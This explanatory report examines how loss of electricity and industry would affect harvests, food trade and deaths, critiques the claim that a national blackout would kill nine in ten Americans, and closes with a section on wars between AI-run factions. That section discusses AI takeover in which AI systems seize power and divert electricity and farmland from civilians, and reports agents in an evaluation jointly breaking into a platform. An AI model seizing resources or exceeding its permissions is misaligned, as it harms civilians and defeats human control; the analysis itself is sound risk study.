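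A more basic weakness is that the regression compares different places today and has no data on farms that suddenly lose their inputs. Farmers who now use little fertiliser have seeds, tools and skills suited to that, while a farmer in Iowa has a combine harvester and hybrid maize whose saved seed grows poorly. Moersdorf and colleagues had no suitable data on seeds, crop varieties or farmers' knowledge, and they think most of the missing factors would make losses worse. The comparison also produces at least one implausible result, that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides.

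They held back a fifth of the squares when fitting the model, tested it on those, and considered the fit good. The test was fairly easy to pass, since they picked those squares at random and most would have had near neighbours among the squares used for fitting. It also couldn't show whether the model works in a world without industry. Yields might at first fall less than predicted, because heavily fertilised soil keeps some nutrients for several years. They might then keep falling after the second year as the soil loses those nutrients. At Rothamsted in England, a wheat plot that has had no fertiliser since 1843 yields only about 1 tonne per hectare, a small fraction of the yield on fertilised plots nearby.

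### What exporters could still sell

Many countries can't feed themselves even in a good year. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled how food trade in 2022 would change under the yield losses for the years after stocks run out. Most countries would lose 25 to 50% of their food imports. Wheat imports would typically fall by 20 to 30%, though some countries in Africa and Europe would lose 40 to 60%. The pattern of trade would change little because every major exporter would lose part, but not all, of its harvest. Russia would become slightly more important because its farmers use less fertiliser than those in Central Europe or the United States.

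The model reduces each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields, which is probably too optimistic. If a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30, a 30% fall in yield means that in the model it exports 21 tonnes and eats 49. Its government would be more likely to keep all 70 tonnes at home, leaving importers with nothing. The model also leaves out the wider effects of losing industry, such as ships without fuel and ports without working cranes.

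Animal feed is one large buffer, since much of the grain in trade, especially maize and soybeans, goes to livestock. If an exporting country slaughtered most of its pigs and chickens, its people could eat the grain saved, and the country might still have some to sell. Jehn and colleagues point out that livestock farming is useful in a crisis because it keeps large stores of grain that people could eat.

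A blackout in one country could also cause hunger abroad. The United States is a leading exporter of wheat, maize and soybeans, and Jehn and colleagues consider its central place in the trade network the system's main weakness. A pulse that stopped American exports for a year would raise food prices even in countries that still had electricity.

### How nuclear winter differs

A high-altitude nuclear explosion doesn't set cities on fire, so by itself it doesn't produce the smoke that could block sunlight for years and cause a nuclear winter. Farmers left without industry would still have normal sunshine, rain and growing seasons.

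Jehn and colleagues compared infrastructure loss with a war between India and Pakistan in which 250 weapons put 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. The typical country's wheat yield falls by a similar amount in both scenarios, but the war damages trade far more, and most countries lose 50 to 100% of their food imports. The cold reduces yields most at high latitudes in the Northern Hemisphere, where Canada, Russia and the United States grow much of the wheat that other countries buy. Australia would be the only large wheat exporter left. If a war caused both the cold and the loss of industry, many countries would lose 70 to 100% of their imports. This is less than the sum of the separate losses because a lack of fertiliser can't further reduce yields where it is already too cold to grow wheat.

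A larger nuclear war would be worse for harvests than any loss of industry. In a model by a separate team at Penn State University, reported by ScienceBlog, 150 million tonnes of soot cut the world maize harvest by 80%, and yields took 7 to 12 years to recover. If only infrastructure were lost, yields would start to recover as soon as farmers could get fuel and fertiliser again.

People can respond better to a nuclear winter if industry survives. They can ship food, move crops to warmer places and build factories that make food from natural gas or wood, though most of these remedies need electricity. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade greatly mitigate global famine* models a nuclear winter that causes a global famine if countries neither trade nor adapt. If they do both, there could be enough food for everyone.

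### From a smaller harvest to hunger

A 45% fall in yields doesn't mean that 45% of people starve, because the world grows far more food than people eat. Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, put annual food production at the equivalent of 3.8 billion tonnes of dry carbohydrate. For the 7.4 billion people then alive, that comes to:

3.8 billion tonnes × 4 million kcal per tonne ÷ 365 days ÷ 7.4 billion people = about 5,600 kcal each a day

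More than a third of the world's crop calories go to animals, which return only a fraction of them as meat, milk and eggs. Cole and colleagues estimate that about 35% of food is lost after the harvest, through spoilage, transport and household waste, and think people could halve that loss. The table starts from 5,600 kilocalories and shows how much would be left to eat after a fall of 30%, 45% or 60%. The first two figures are roughly the averages from Moersdorf and colleagues' results, and the third is Cole and colleagues' assumption.

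| Use of the harvest | Yields down 30% | Yields down 45% | Yields down 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People eat all of it and halve their waste | 3,200 | 2,500 | 1,850 |
| People eat all of it but waste as much as now | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,450 |
| Animals get a quarter, and people halve their waste | 2,400 | 1,900 | 1,400 |
| Animals get a quarter, and people waste as much as now | 1,900 | 1,500 | 1,100 |

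People need about 2,100 kilocalories a day on average. With yields down 45%, the world would have enough only if nearly all the grain went to people and they wasted much less of it. Wasting less would be difficult because refrigerators would stop, and drying food over wood fires takes labour and fuel. The table also leaves out the part of each harvest that farmers have to keep as seed.

Without tractors, some grain may have to go to working animals. In Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues' *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* (2025), draught animals eat 25% of the wheat. Cole and colleagues expected the animals to live mainly on straw and other residues that people can't eat. Farmers fed draught animals this way for centuries, though hard-working oxen usually got some grain too.

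The world has plenty of cattle for farm work, about 1.4 billion, or one for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land. Before industry, one draught animal typically worked 7.4 hectares. But farmers bred most of today's cattle for milk or beef, few have ever pulled a plough, and rich countries have hardly any ploughs or harnesses for them. Fewer than 2% of Americans work in farming, and millions of others would have to learn to plant and harvest by hand. Moersdorf and colleagues see the first year, while some fuel is left, as the time to make tools and train people and animals. A government that used its diesel for something else would lose that time to prepare.

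Food stocks could make up part of a shortfall. Cole and colleagues estimate that the world has about four months of food, assuming people eat little meat and waste little, and Moersdorf and colleagues give a range of four to seven months. If the harvest provides 1,900 of the 2,100 kilocalories that people need each day, four months of stocks can fill the gap for about three and a half years. If it provides 1,500, they last 14 months. However, the stocks are held away from most of the people who would be hungry. Oceania has about 13 months of stocks and Africa has less than two.

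The number of deaths depends on how people share what is left. Suppose the average supply is 1,900 kilocalories per person per day and stocks have run out. If everyone gets an equal share, people lose weight and some of the weakest die, mostly of infections. If most people take the full 2,100 until the food is gone, about 760 million of 8 billion get nothing. With an average supply of 1,500, the number without food rises to 2.3 billion. Real sharing falls between these two patterns, so the figures are limits for an extreme case, not forecasts.

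Markets alone would distribute food very unequally. *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock* (Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues, 2026) found that cereal prices could rise more than tenfold in a long, severe shock. A family that already spends half its income on food couldn't afford the same amount if food prices more than doubled. In the model, poor people did better when governments and traders correctly forecast how bad the shock would be, presumably because governments and traders then began saving grain earlier. A blackout that also cut communications would leave them without good data for those forecasts.

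### Could everyone eat without industry?

Cole and colleagues concluded that the world could meet 115% of its food needs if yields fell to their pre-industrial level, about 60% below today's. They wrote that humanity's food needs "could be relatively easily maintained", even during a long loss of electricity and industry. They deliberately left economics and politics for later work, so the claim is only about what is technically possible.

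Even on those terms, their 15% surplus is doubtful. They give an average supply of 2,400 kilocalories, but their own inputs for production, yields and waste lead to about 1,850 (first row of the table), which is 12% less than what is needed to feed everyone. Leaving the remaining waste out of the calculation would produce a difference of about this size.

Their assumption about yields is probably too pessimistic, though. They based it on Japanese rice yields in 1870, which were about 40% below the world average for 2000, and American wheat yields in 1860, which were about 70% below it. Farmers now know much more about soil nutrients, crop rotation and pests, and they have better varieties. If yields fell by 45%, as in Moersdorf and colleagues' model, the same method would give about 2,500 kilocalories.

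The disagreement is greatest for Europe. The losses in the second column follow from Cole and colleagues' estimates of how far each continent's productivity exceeds its pre-industrial level.

| Continent | Yield loss, Cole and colleagues | Yield loss once stocks run out, Moersdorf and colleagues | Food per person a day, Cole and colleagues (kcal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 58% | 48% | 5,500 |
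| South America | 50% | 44% | 3,300 |
| Europe | 86% | 44% | 1,300 |
| Asia | 50% | about 32% | 2,200 |
| Oceania | 58% | 48% | 7,400 |
| Africa | 23% | about 26% | 1,800 |

With so little food in Europe and Africa, Cole and colleagues calculated that 440 million people would have to move, 280 million of them from Europe, and that nearly all of the 440 million would go to North America. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) argued in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* that ships fitted with sails could carry them. To finish within a year, the ships would have to take on 1.2 million people every day, and North America would have to accept 400 million newcomers during the worst crisis in its history, so no government would plan on such a migration.

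Most of the migration may be unnecessary. The figure for Europe is based on the assumption that all its crops would do as badly as wheat, whose yield there is now seven times the pre-industrial level. If the loss were 44%, as Moersdorf and colleagues estimated, Europe would have about 5,100 kilocalories per person a day and its people would not need to leave. Africa's shortfall of 300 kilocalories per person a day equals about 40 million tonnes of grain a year, less than a tenth of what ships carry now. If any ships are running, sending that grain looks far easier than moving 160 million people. Cole and colleagues also thought that other food sources would probably make relocation between continents unnecessary.

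Clearing land for crops is a less promising source. Cole and colleagues suggested that killing and burning all the world's forests to plant crops could raise the food supply to 380% of needs. *Expansion of cropland area during an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario* found that land clearing in a nuclear winter, with working machinery, would meet only 9 to 34% of calorie needs by the end of the first year. If industry failed but sunlight stayed normal, crops would grow better, but clearing land with axes would be much slower than with bulldozers.

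Monteiro and colleagues modelled a severe nuclear winter combined with a loss of industry, a much harsher case than Cole and colleagues considered. In their model, farmers using draught animals eventually grew enough wheat to meet 80% of the world's calorie needs, but only 30% could be met after the animals were fed and trade had collapsed. Global totals like Cole and colleagues' 115% don't account for failures of distribution, because they count surplus grain in Canada as food available to people in Kenya.

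The world could therefore plausibly grow enough food without industry, but feeding everyone would likely be difficult. The most dangerous period would probably be the first two or three years, before people had learned to farm by hand and while food was still far from those who needed it.

### Evidence from outside one research group

Nearly all the recent studies of farming without industry come from one small network. Denkenberger co-authored the papers by Cole, Abdelkhaliq, Moersdorf, Blouin, Jehn, Monteiro and Hinge. He works with ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, whose mission is to prepare for catastrophic failures of the food system. That mission gives it reason to emphasise both that the danger is serious and that preparation would help. The papers differ in their findings, as Moersdorf and colleagues revised the earlier yield estimate and Monteiro and colleagues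 reached a much bleaker result than Cole and colleagues. But they share data and assumptions. Jehn and colleagues took their yields directly from Moersdorf and colleagues, so an error in those yields would carry through to the results for trade.

Jehn and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ahvo and others, which also found that high-yielding regions would suffer most from losing fertiliser, pesticides and machinery. SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume II*, an international scientific assessment from the 1980s, considered the loss of these inputs separately from any change in climate. It found that losing the inputs and a changed climate together could leave little or no farm output across as much as a hemisphere. It also examined how many people the remaining production and distribution could support, and listed the breakdown of trade and society among the causes of food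 shortages after a nuclear war.

The best real-world evidence may come from Cuba and North Korea, which both lost cheap Soviet fuel and fertiliser around 1991. Cubans' average diet fell by about a third, to under 1,900 kilocalories a day, and adults lost several kilograms. Tens of thousands of people developed nerve damage from poor nutrition, but the state rationed food to everyone and there was no mass starvation. In North Korea, harvests collapsed, floods in 1995 worsened the shortage, and the government's distribution system stopped feeding much of the population. Estimates of the dead range from about 240,000 to over a million, in a population of about 22 million. Both countries kept some electricity and could still import food, so neither is a full test of life without industry.

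## The claim that nine in ten Americans would die

The claim that a long national blackout would kill nine in ten Americans within a year has circulated in American politics since 2008. Witnesses have repeated it to Congress, and magazines and websites often credit it to the EMP Commission, though it comes from a novel. The Commission's chairman agreed with the figure at a hearing, but there appears to be no published calculation behind it, and it is much higher than the evidence supports. For comparison, North Korea's famine in the 1990s killed about one person in twenty, by the higher estimates.

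### A novel at a House hearing

On 10 July 2008, William Graham, the Commission's chairman, presented its new report on critical infrastructure to the House Armed Services Committee. Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman from Maryland who had long campaigned on the issue, described William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, which he had read before publication. In the book, a nuclear explosion high above the United States shuts down infrastructure across the country. A year later, 90% of Americans are dead and only 25,000 people are left in New York City. In the hills of North Carolina, where the story takes place, 80% have died. Bartlett asked Graham whether this was a realistic picture of what a very strong pulse could do.

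Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range," according to the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). He said there was no experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people, most of whom don't provide their own food. He calculated that 10% of the population would be 30 million, "probably the range where we could survive as a basically rural economy".

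Graham started from the novel's figure and checked whether the number of survivors sounded reasonable. He mentioned no model and no estimate of the food supply. Thirty million survivors does fit a rural past, since the United States had about 31 million people in 1860. But if 80% of Americans had died in the novel, the 60 million survivors would also have fit a rural past, since the country had 63 million people in 1890.

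The novel came out in March 2009 and became a bestseller. Its afterword, by a navy officer, refers to the Commission's reports, so readers could easily assume the novel's death toll came from the Commission.

### How the figure spread

Pry (2014), who had worked on the Commission's staff, told a House subcommittee that a solar superstorm or a nuclear pulse "could kill 9 of 10 Americans". He thereby extended the claim to solar storms, whereas Bartlett had asked only about an exceptionally strong nuclear pulse. In *The EMP Threat*, Pry (2015) changed the wording to "up to 9 of 10", which is consistent with any smaller death toll. He cited no source for the number in either passage.

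In 2014 James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told a House committee that two thirds of Americans would probably die and that other experts put the loss closer to 90%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is US vulnerable to EMP attack?*. In his written testimony the next year, *Heading Toward An EMP Catastrophe* (Woolsey, 2015), he attributed the figure of "up to 90 percent" to the Commission. Power Magazine reported that when a senator asked him at that hearing what a year or two without the grid would do, he repeated both estimates and said the Commission's 2008 report dealt with the question briefly.

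PJ Media (2015) repeated Woolsey's attribution of the claim to the Commission. Security Magazine's *Experts Warn of EMP Disaster* (2014) called Pry a member of the Commission, although the 2008 report lists him among its staff. The American Legion's *EMP threat 'as real as the sun'* gave the 90% toll right after citing Commission members' warning to Congress. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* defended the figure as testimony from the Commission. That is partly fair, since Graham was speaking for the Commission and said "we". But he was answering a question about a novel, and he didn't say that the Commission had made its own estimate of the toll.

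### What the Commission wrote

The report that Graham presented that day is more cautious than his answer. The EMP Commission wrote in the preface that losing significant parts of the grid for a substantial period would probably be catastrophic and that "many people may ultimately die". The chapter on food explains that most people are virtually incapacitated after two weeks without eating and die after one or two months, but it doesn't estimate how many Americans would starve.

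Two of the Commission's other reports contain similar warnings without giving a percentage. In 2004 the Commission warned of "irreversible effects on the country's ability to support its population", a passage The National Interest quotes. In its 2017 report, it warned that a long blackout could kill a large fraction of the population, and added that fewer than 60 million people lived in the United States in the 1800s and that they had skills most Americans now lack. The Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water* quotes that comparison.

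The 2019 review article *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* searched congressional testimony, government reports and scientific papers for the origin of the 90% figure. It found no published model behind the number and no primary source that it could confirm. The review cites Pry's 2015 statement for the claim. It says that Graham, the Commission's chairman, gave no estimate, but it relies on a 2004 hearing and misses what he said in 2008. The review describes a long blackout as a serious danger and calls for a plan to survive one, so there was no obvious reason for it to dismiss the figure.

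Woolsey's lower estimate may also come from comparing populations. The National Interest points out that in 1922, before electricity had reached most of the countryside, the United States had 110 million people, two thirds fewer than today. If that is the source, the two estimates differ only in the comparison year.

### The argument behind the number

A number without a calculation behind it can still be right. Its defenders' reasoning amounts to four premises:

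1. The whole national grid is down for a year.
2. Nearly everything else that people depend on fails with it.
3. No outside help or emergency measures make much difference.
4. Within that year, the population falls to what the land supported before electricity.

These premises are connected, because a longer and wider blackout makes it harder to keep anything else running or to organise relief. It would therefore be a mistake to guess a probability for each and multiply them. But if any one of the four is false, far fewer than 90% of Americans would die.

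### A year without power everywhere

The first premise goes beyond most of what even pessimistic experts have said. In 2008 the Commission expected a year-long outage only in parts of the grid. It first said in 2017 that a nationwide blackout could plausibly last a year or longer. No published test or simulation has found that much damage.

At the 2015 hearing, Joseph McClelland, an official at the federal energy regulator, described one of the most alarming studies, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory carried out in 2010 for three federal agencies (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Protecting the Electric Grid from the Potential Threats of Solar Storms*, 2016). It concluded that a solar storm like the one of May 1921 could damage or destroy over 300 large transformers and cut off power to 130 million people, some of them for years. Even if all 130 million died,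 the toll would be 39% of the population. A 2013 report for the insurer Lloyd's, which the 2019 review cites, estimated that a stronger storm would put 20 to 40 million Americans at risk of outages lasting up to one or two years.

The argument requires every region to stay without power for twelve months. A nuclear pulse could do more damage than a solar storm, and several explosions could black out the whole country at first. But if a quarter of the country had power again after two months, refineries, mills and pharmaceutical plants there could start supplying the rest.

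### Cars, trains and water

Bartlett described a country in which people could travel only on foot or in very old cars, and could talk only to whoever was standing next to them. Graham said all the Commission's test data indicated this was accurate. Later in the same hearing, he reported that the Commission had exposed about 50 vehicles to a simulated pulse and that about 10% of them stopped running. All but one or two of those restarted when switched off and on.

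The tests that Graham described went up to 25,000 volts per metre, because the owners wanted their cars back in working order. The Department of Energy gives the same figure for the peak from existing threats. Bartlett was asking about a special weapon producing up to 200,000, and Graham guessed that quite a few more cars would fail at 50,000 or 100,000. But the 2019 review, citing the Commission's own report, says that vehicles suffered only minor damage at 50,000. Nobody at the hearing produced evidence that nearly all cars would stop.

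Graham also thought that some airliners would crash but others would keep flying, and that parts of the internet might keep working while they had power. According to the 2008 report, railways have enough backup power and supplies to run at reduced capacity for days or weeks. A pulse would therefore leave a lot of machinery working, and the bigger problem would be keeping it supplied with fuel and electricity.

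The second premise is strongest for water. Large treatment plants use so much electricity that the Commission considered backup generators impractical for them. Many people in big cities would fall ill from untreated water. Yet even the highest credible estimate of Iraq's excess deaths in 1991 is 0.6% of the population. Iraq got some power back within months and could ration food, so a year without power or rationing could be much worse, but a toll of 90% would be 150 times the Iraqi estimate.

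### Help and rationing

Relief would be much harder to organise after a national blackout than after any hurricane, because no undamaged states would be left to send crews and supplies, as they could to Puerto Rico. The Commission found that the federal plan for food shortages assumed a disaster affecting about 10,000 people. It also noted that two weeks after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, food still wasn't reaching many victims, although the rest of the country was unharmed.

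But the third premise requires relief to fail almost everywhere for a year. Countries outside the reach of the pulse could send food, fuel and generators by sea, and American forces abroad would still have ships and aircraft. In the novel, the military arrives to rebuild the town only after a year.

The country also has a great deal of food in store. The 2008 report puts private grain stocks at more than 255 million tonnes:

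255 million tonnes × 3.5 million kcal per tonne ÷ (330 million people × 2,100 kcal a day) = about 1,290 days

Stored grain would feed everyone for three and a half years, though stocks are much lower just before the harvest. The federal government's 1.7 million tonnes would last only about nine days, so officials would have to take over private grain. The Commission recommended planning how to process and deliver it. Moving the grain by rail would need little diesel, but milling and local delivery would be harder.

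Officials could plausibly fail at this for weeks, and in some cities for months. But for 90% of Americans to die, they would also have to fail in the Midwest, where the grain is. About a fifth of the population lives there. If everyone outside the region died, the toll would be about 80%, so reaching 90% would require about half of Midwesterners to die too. Many Midwesterners live in large cities such as Chicago and Detroit, but those cities are a few hours by train from the silos.

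### How many people the land could feed

The fourth premise treats a past population as the number of people the country could feed without electricity. The result depends heavily on the year:

| Year | US population (millions) | Deaths needed to bring 330 million down to that number |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 31.4 | 90% |
| 1880 | 50.2 | 85% |
| 1900 | 76.2 | 77% |
| 1922 | 110 | 67% |

New York got its first electric grid in 1882, so the 1880 population of about 50 million is the natural choice for a country without electricity. But farming used little electricity for decades after that. In 1930, when the United States had 123 million people, only about one farm in ten had electricity.

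Each of these populations was smaller than the land could have fed. In 1880 the United States exported about a third of its wheat, and settlers had yet to plough much of the Great Plains. The population was 50 million because of past births and immigration, not a limit on food. Cole and colleagues estimated that even at pre-industrial yields, North America could supply 5,500 kilocalories per person a day, more than twice what people need.

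A better reason for pessimism is the shortage of people and animals to do farm work. According to the Commission, about 30 million Americans lived on farms in 1900, 39% of the population. The same share today would be nearly 130 million people, but only about 4.5 million lived on farms when the Commission reported. Lowell Wood, a Commission member, told Congress in 2004 that the country no longer had the horses and mules that pulled farm machinery in the 1880s. If electricity and fuel were gone for long enough, he said, "we would miss the harvest, and we would starve the following winter".

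Wood was right that farmers couldn't quickly go back to horses, but people don't starve after a failed harvest while they still have grain to eat. Even if the land could feed only 50 million people from the first day of the blackout, 255 million tonnes of stored grain could feed the other 280 million for about four years, provided it reached them. The number of deaths in the first year therefore depends much more on moving and processing food than on how much farmers could grow.

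The speed of the deaths is also hard to believe. For 90% of a population to die in twelve months at a steady rate, about 17% of those still alive would have to die each month. In Leningrad in January 1942, the worst month of the siege, about 4% died. The whole siege killed roughly a third of the civilians trapped there. Even in *Nuclear Crash*, it takes two years for almost 60% of Americans to die.

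### What defenders of the figure get right

No modern country has lost all its electricity for a year, so nobody can rule out a very high toll from experience. Even Leningrad under siege had rationing and some food deliveries. In a city with no deliveries, most people who couldn't leave would starve within a few months. Estimates based on short blackouts also leave out violence, which could spread if people thought no food was coming.

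Defenders are also right that the danger would be very serious even if the toll were a fraction of the one claimed. If 5% of Americans died, over 16 million people would be dead, more than ten times as many as have died in all of the country's wars. At the hearing, Bartlett compared protecting the grid to insuring a house against a fire that will probably never happen, an argument that doesn't depend on 90% of the population dying.

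### What the evidence allows instead

After a single high-altitude explosion, a blackout would most likely last days to weeks. At the death rates seen in past outages, it would kill hundreds to tens of thousands of people, and many more if dialysis clinics ran out of fuel.

A year-long blackout across the whole country could kill a few million Americans or more than 100 million, depending mainly on how much of the stored grain reached the cities. If Americans had about as much access to food as people in the western Netherlands did in the winter of 1944–45, and died at the same rate, the toll would be about 3 million. Losing insulin and dialysis could kill up to 2.5 million more, bringing the total to between 1 and 2% of the population. If the country as a whole starved as Leningrad did, about a third of the population, or more than 100 million people, would die. The true toll could fall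 outside this range, since neither case closely matches the modern United States.

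## How a war between AI-run factions would reach civilian supplies

No war between AI-run factions has happened, and no study appears to model how many civilians one would kill. The nearest precedent is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) reports that American forces used AI to sort intelligence and recommend targets, and carried out 900 strikes in 12 hours. But people still commanded both sides and ran their factories, so that war offers little evidence of how AI-run factions would treat civilians.

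Civilians could lose electricity, water, food or medicine in four main ways. A faction could destroy the power stations and factories that its enemy's AI needs, or disable them by cyberattack. It could take electricity, fuel, land or transport for its own war effort. Finally, the AI systems that had come to run civilian services could fail. These can overlap, so a city might lose its water because bombs hit a power station and the AI that scheduled repairs also failed.

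### Destroying power and industry

AI systems run in data centres, which use a lot of electricity, and an AI-run army would also need factories to make drones, robots and chips. In many places, data centres and factories share a grid with homes, hospitals and waterworks, so a faction might black out a whole region to stop its enemy's AI. This would make sense only if the enemy's AI depended on the public grid and striking the grid looked more useful than striking the data centres. The blackout would kill many civilians only if the damage outlasted civilian reserves of fuel, water and medicine.

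Iran attacked data centres in the 2026 war. On 1 March, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon confirmed this, as Fortune (2026) reported. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones into which Amazon divides its Emirati data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran said that it had targeted the data centres. It also published a list of technology targets that included Microsoft and Google sites, and argued that such sites were legitimate targets because they served its enemies' forces.

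Amazon warned at once that recovery from the drone strikes on its data centers would be prolonged (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Drone activity disrupted its Bahrain operations again later in March (The Nation Thailand, *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*). In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed the company's main site there with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon does not seem to have confirmed this, but in September it still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its UAE zones (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026).

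These attacks are good evidence that armies now think computing is worth destroying, but much weaker evidence that civilians would lose power as a result, because Iran hit the data centres themselves. An attacker that can do that has no need to cut power to a city. A blackout can also be a poor way to stop AI, because data centres usually have generators and stored fuel. Most homes have neither, so civilians would lose power first.

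That objection gets weaker as data centres become harder to hit. The Emirates is considering putting them underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If a faction buried its computers or spread them over hundreds of sites, its enemy might instead attack the electricity supply that the computers share with everyone else.

If a faction generated its own electricity, its enemy would have much less reason to attack the public grid. Some companies already build gas-fired power stations beside their data centres, and a faction at war would probably go further. But that faction would also lose little if the public grid failed for some other reason, and might be slow to repair it.

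### Cyberattacks and how long they last

In December 2015, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 people in western Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within hours. If everyone affected was without power for six hours, the outage came to about 50,000 person-days, less than 1/400 of the total for the 2025 Iberian blackout. At that blackout's death rate, it would have killed fewer than one person.

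Ten years later, attackers tried to wreck equipment and data across Poland's energy system during a cold, snowy spell. On 29 December 2025 they hit at least 30 wind and solar farms and a heat-and-power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the companies that run the local grids but kept generating, and security software blocked the attack on the plant. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, found that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

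Poland did not disclose another attack from the same month until August 2026. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), hackers stopped a turbine at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The staff reacted quickly, the outage was short and nobody lost heating.

The longest of the recent shutdowns was in Britain, where a cyberattack reportedly kept a small power plant offline for four days in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). Officials said the attack did not threaten the wider grid (Ynet, 2026, *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*). Both articles rely on a single account in The Telegraph, which blamed hackers linked to Iran.

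| Attack | What stopped | For how long | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | Local electricity supply | Hours | Over 200,000 people lost power |
| Poland, December 2025, wind and solar farms | Contact with grid operators | Not published | None |
| Poland, December 2025, smaller heating plant | A turbine and a water treatment system | A short time | None |
| Britain, July 2026 | A small power plant | Four days | No threat to the wider grid |

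Ukraine in December 2026 offers a direct comparison between hacking and bombing. Hackers replaced the home page of the company that distributes Kyiv's electricity, a page people were using to plan around power cuts, according to *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026). Russian strikes caused the long power cuts.

To kill large numbers of people, a cyberattack would have to cut power over a wide area for weeks, and none of these attacks came close. AI could make it easier to cut power over a wide area, because a faction could use thousands of agents at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack. This is evidence that many agents can coordinate an intrusion, but not that they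 could cause a long blackout.

Keeping the power off is harder, because engineers can reinstall software and work many switches by hand, and a hacker who has done no physical damage can't easily prevent that. In their study of American food deliveries, Blouin and colleagues simulated a cyberattack that takes weeks or months to repair, far longer than any case in the table.

Past cases could still be a poor guide to a war, because the attackers would keep coming back. The staff of the smaller Polish plant restored it quickly, but investigators needed more than three months to learn how the hackers got in. During that time, an enemy with the same access could have stopped the turbine repeatedly. Running a network by hand also takes people who know how, and a company that has automated its network may have let most of them go.

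Defenders will have AI too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI-related failures might grow into catastrophes, that AI can help defenders find weaknesses and respond to intrusions. Whether automation makes a network safer depends on each side's skill and the network's design. So far, defenders of power grids have generally done better than attackers, though most of those attackers were not fighting an all-out war.

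### Taking electricity, fuel and land for the war

A faction could also starve civilians without attacking them, by taking the resources they need to survive. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has argued that warring AI systems may need to grow fast or seize resources from people to win. He considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die out after an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions.

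Christiano argues that AI systems would gain little in peacetime by letting people die. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow their growth by something more like a month than a year, which is negligible for a civilisation that expects to last for millions of years. In a war, however, each side wants to be ahead of the other, and a month's delay could decide the outcome.

How much a month matters depends on the speed of growth. Suppose two factions start out equal and each doubles its industrial output every month. If one of them gains a month by taking electricity and farmland from civilians, it will have twice its rival's output. If output takes a year to double, the same month is worth only about 6%:

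2^(1/12) = 1.06

The argument therefore depends on very fast growth and a war long enough for that growth to affect the outcome. If one side could win within days, neither would have time to turn farmland into factories. The argument also depends on the factions being able to do without people and caring very little about them.

When human governments divert resources to war, the effects on civilians can vary widely. In 1942 British officials in Bengal confiscated or destroyed tens of thousands of boats to keep them out of Japanese hands. This deprived fishermen of their living and rice traders of their transport shortly before the famine of 1943. In Britain the war took about half of national income at its peak, but rationing kept people fed, and infant mortality in England and Wales was lower in 1945 than in 1939. The British government needed its own population as workers, soldiers and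 voters, while the rural poor of Bengal had little influence over it. An AI-run faction with enough robots might not need any people, and so might lack this reason to keep them fed.

Keeping people alive would at first take very little of an AI-run faction's resources. Water and sewage systems use only a few per cent of American electricity, so a faction could take most of the country's power and still leave enough to run them. Moving grain to the cities by rail would take very little diesel. Christiano makes a similar point about peacetime, arguing that even a slight preference for human survival could be enough to save people because so few resources are needed. Human leaders with any say in a faction's decisions would presumably have a strong preference for it.

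Solar farms could eventually displace crops if the factions' economies grew fast enough. Solar farms on less than 1% of American land could generate as much electricity as the country uses now, leaving plenty of land for crops. But if electricity use doubled every month, solar farms that started on 0.5% of the land would cover 64% of it after seven months. No known economy has grown nearly that fast, and shortages of metals or machinery would probably slow growth well before then. If electricity use took years to grow that much, the war would probably be over before the factions needed much farmland.

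Diversion can be reversed more quickly than bombing. A power station that a faction has requisitioned still works, so civilians could have their electricity back as soon as the faction released it. A truce would therefore help them more than it would after bombing, but only if it came before people had run out of food and medicine.

### When AI runs civilian services

Hospitals, water companies and food distributors could come to rely on AI to order supplies, schedule repairs and send out lorries. In a war, they could lose that AI if an attack destroyed its data centre or the military took its computers. The company that runs it might also side with the enemy and withdraw the service. People would die in large numbers only if nobody could do the work another way before stocks ran out.

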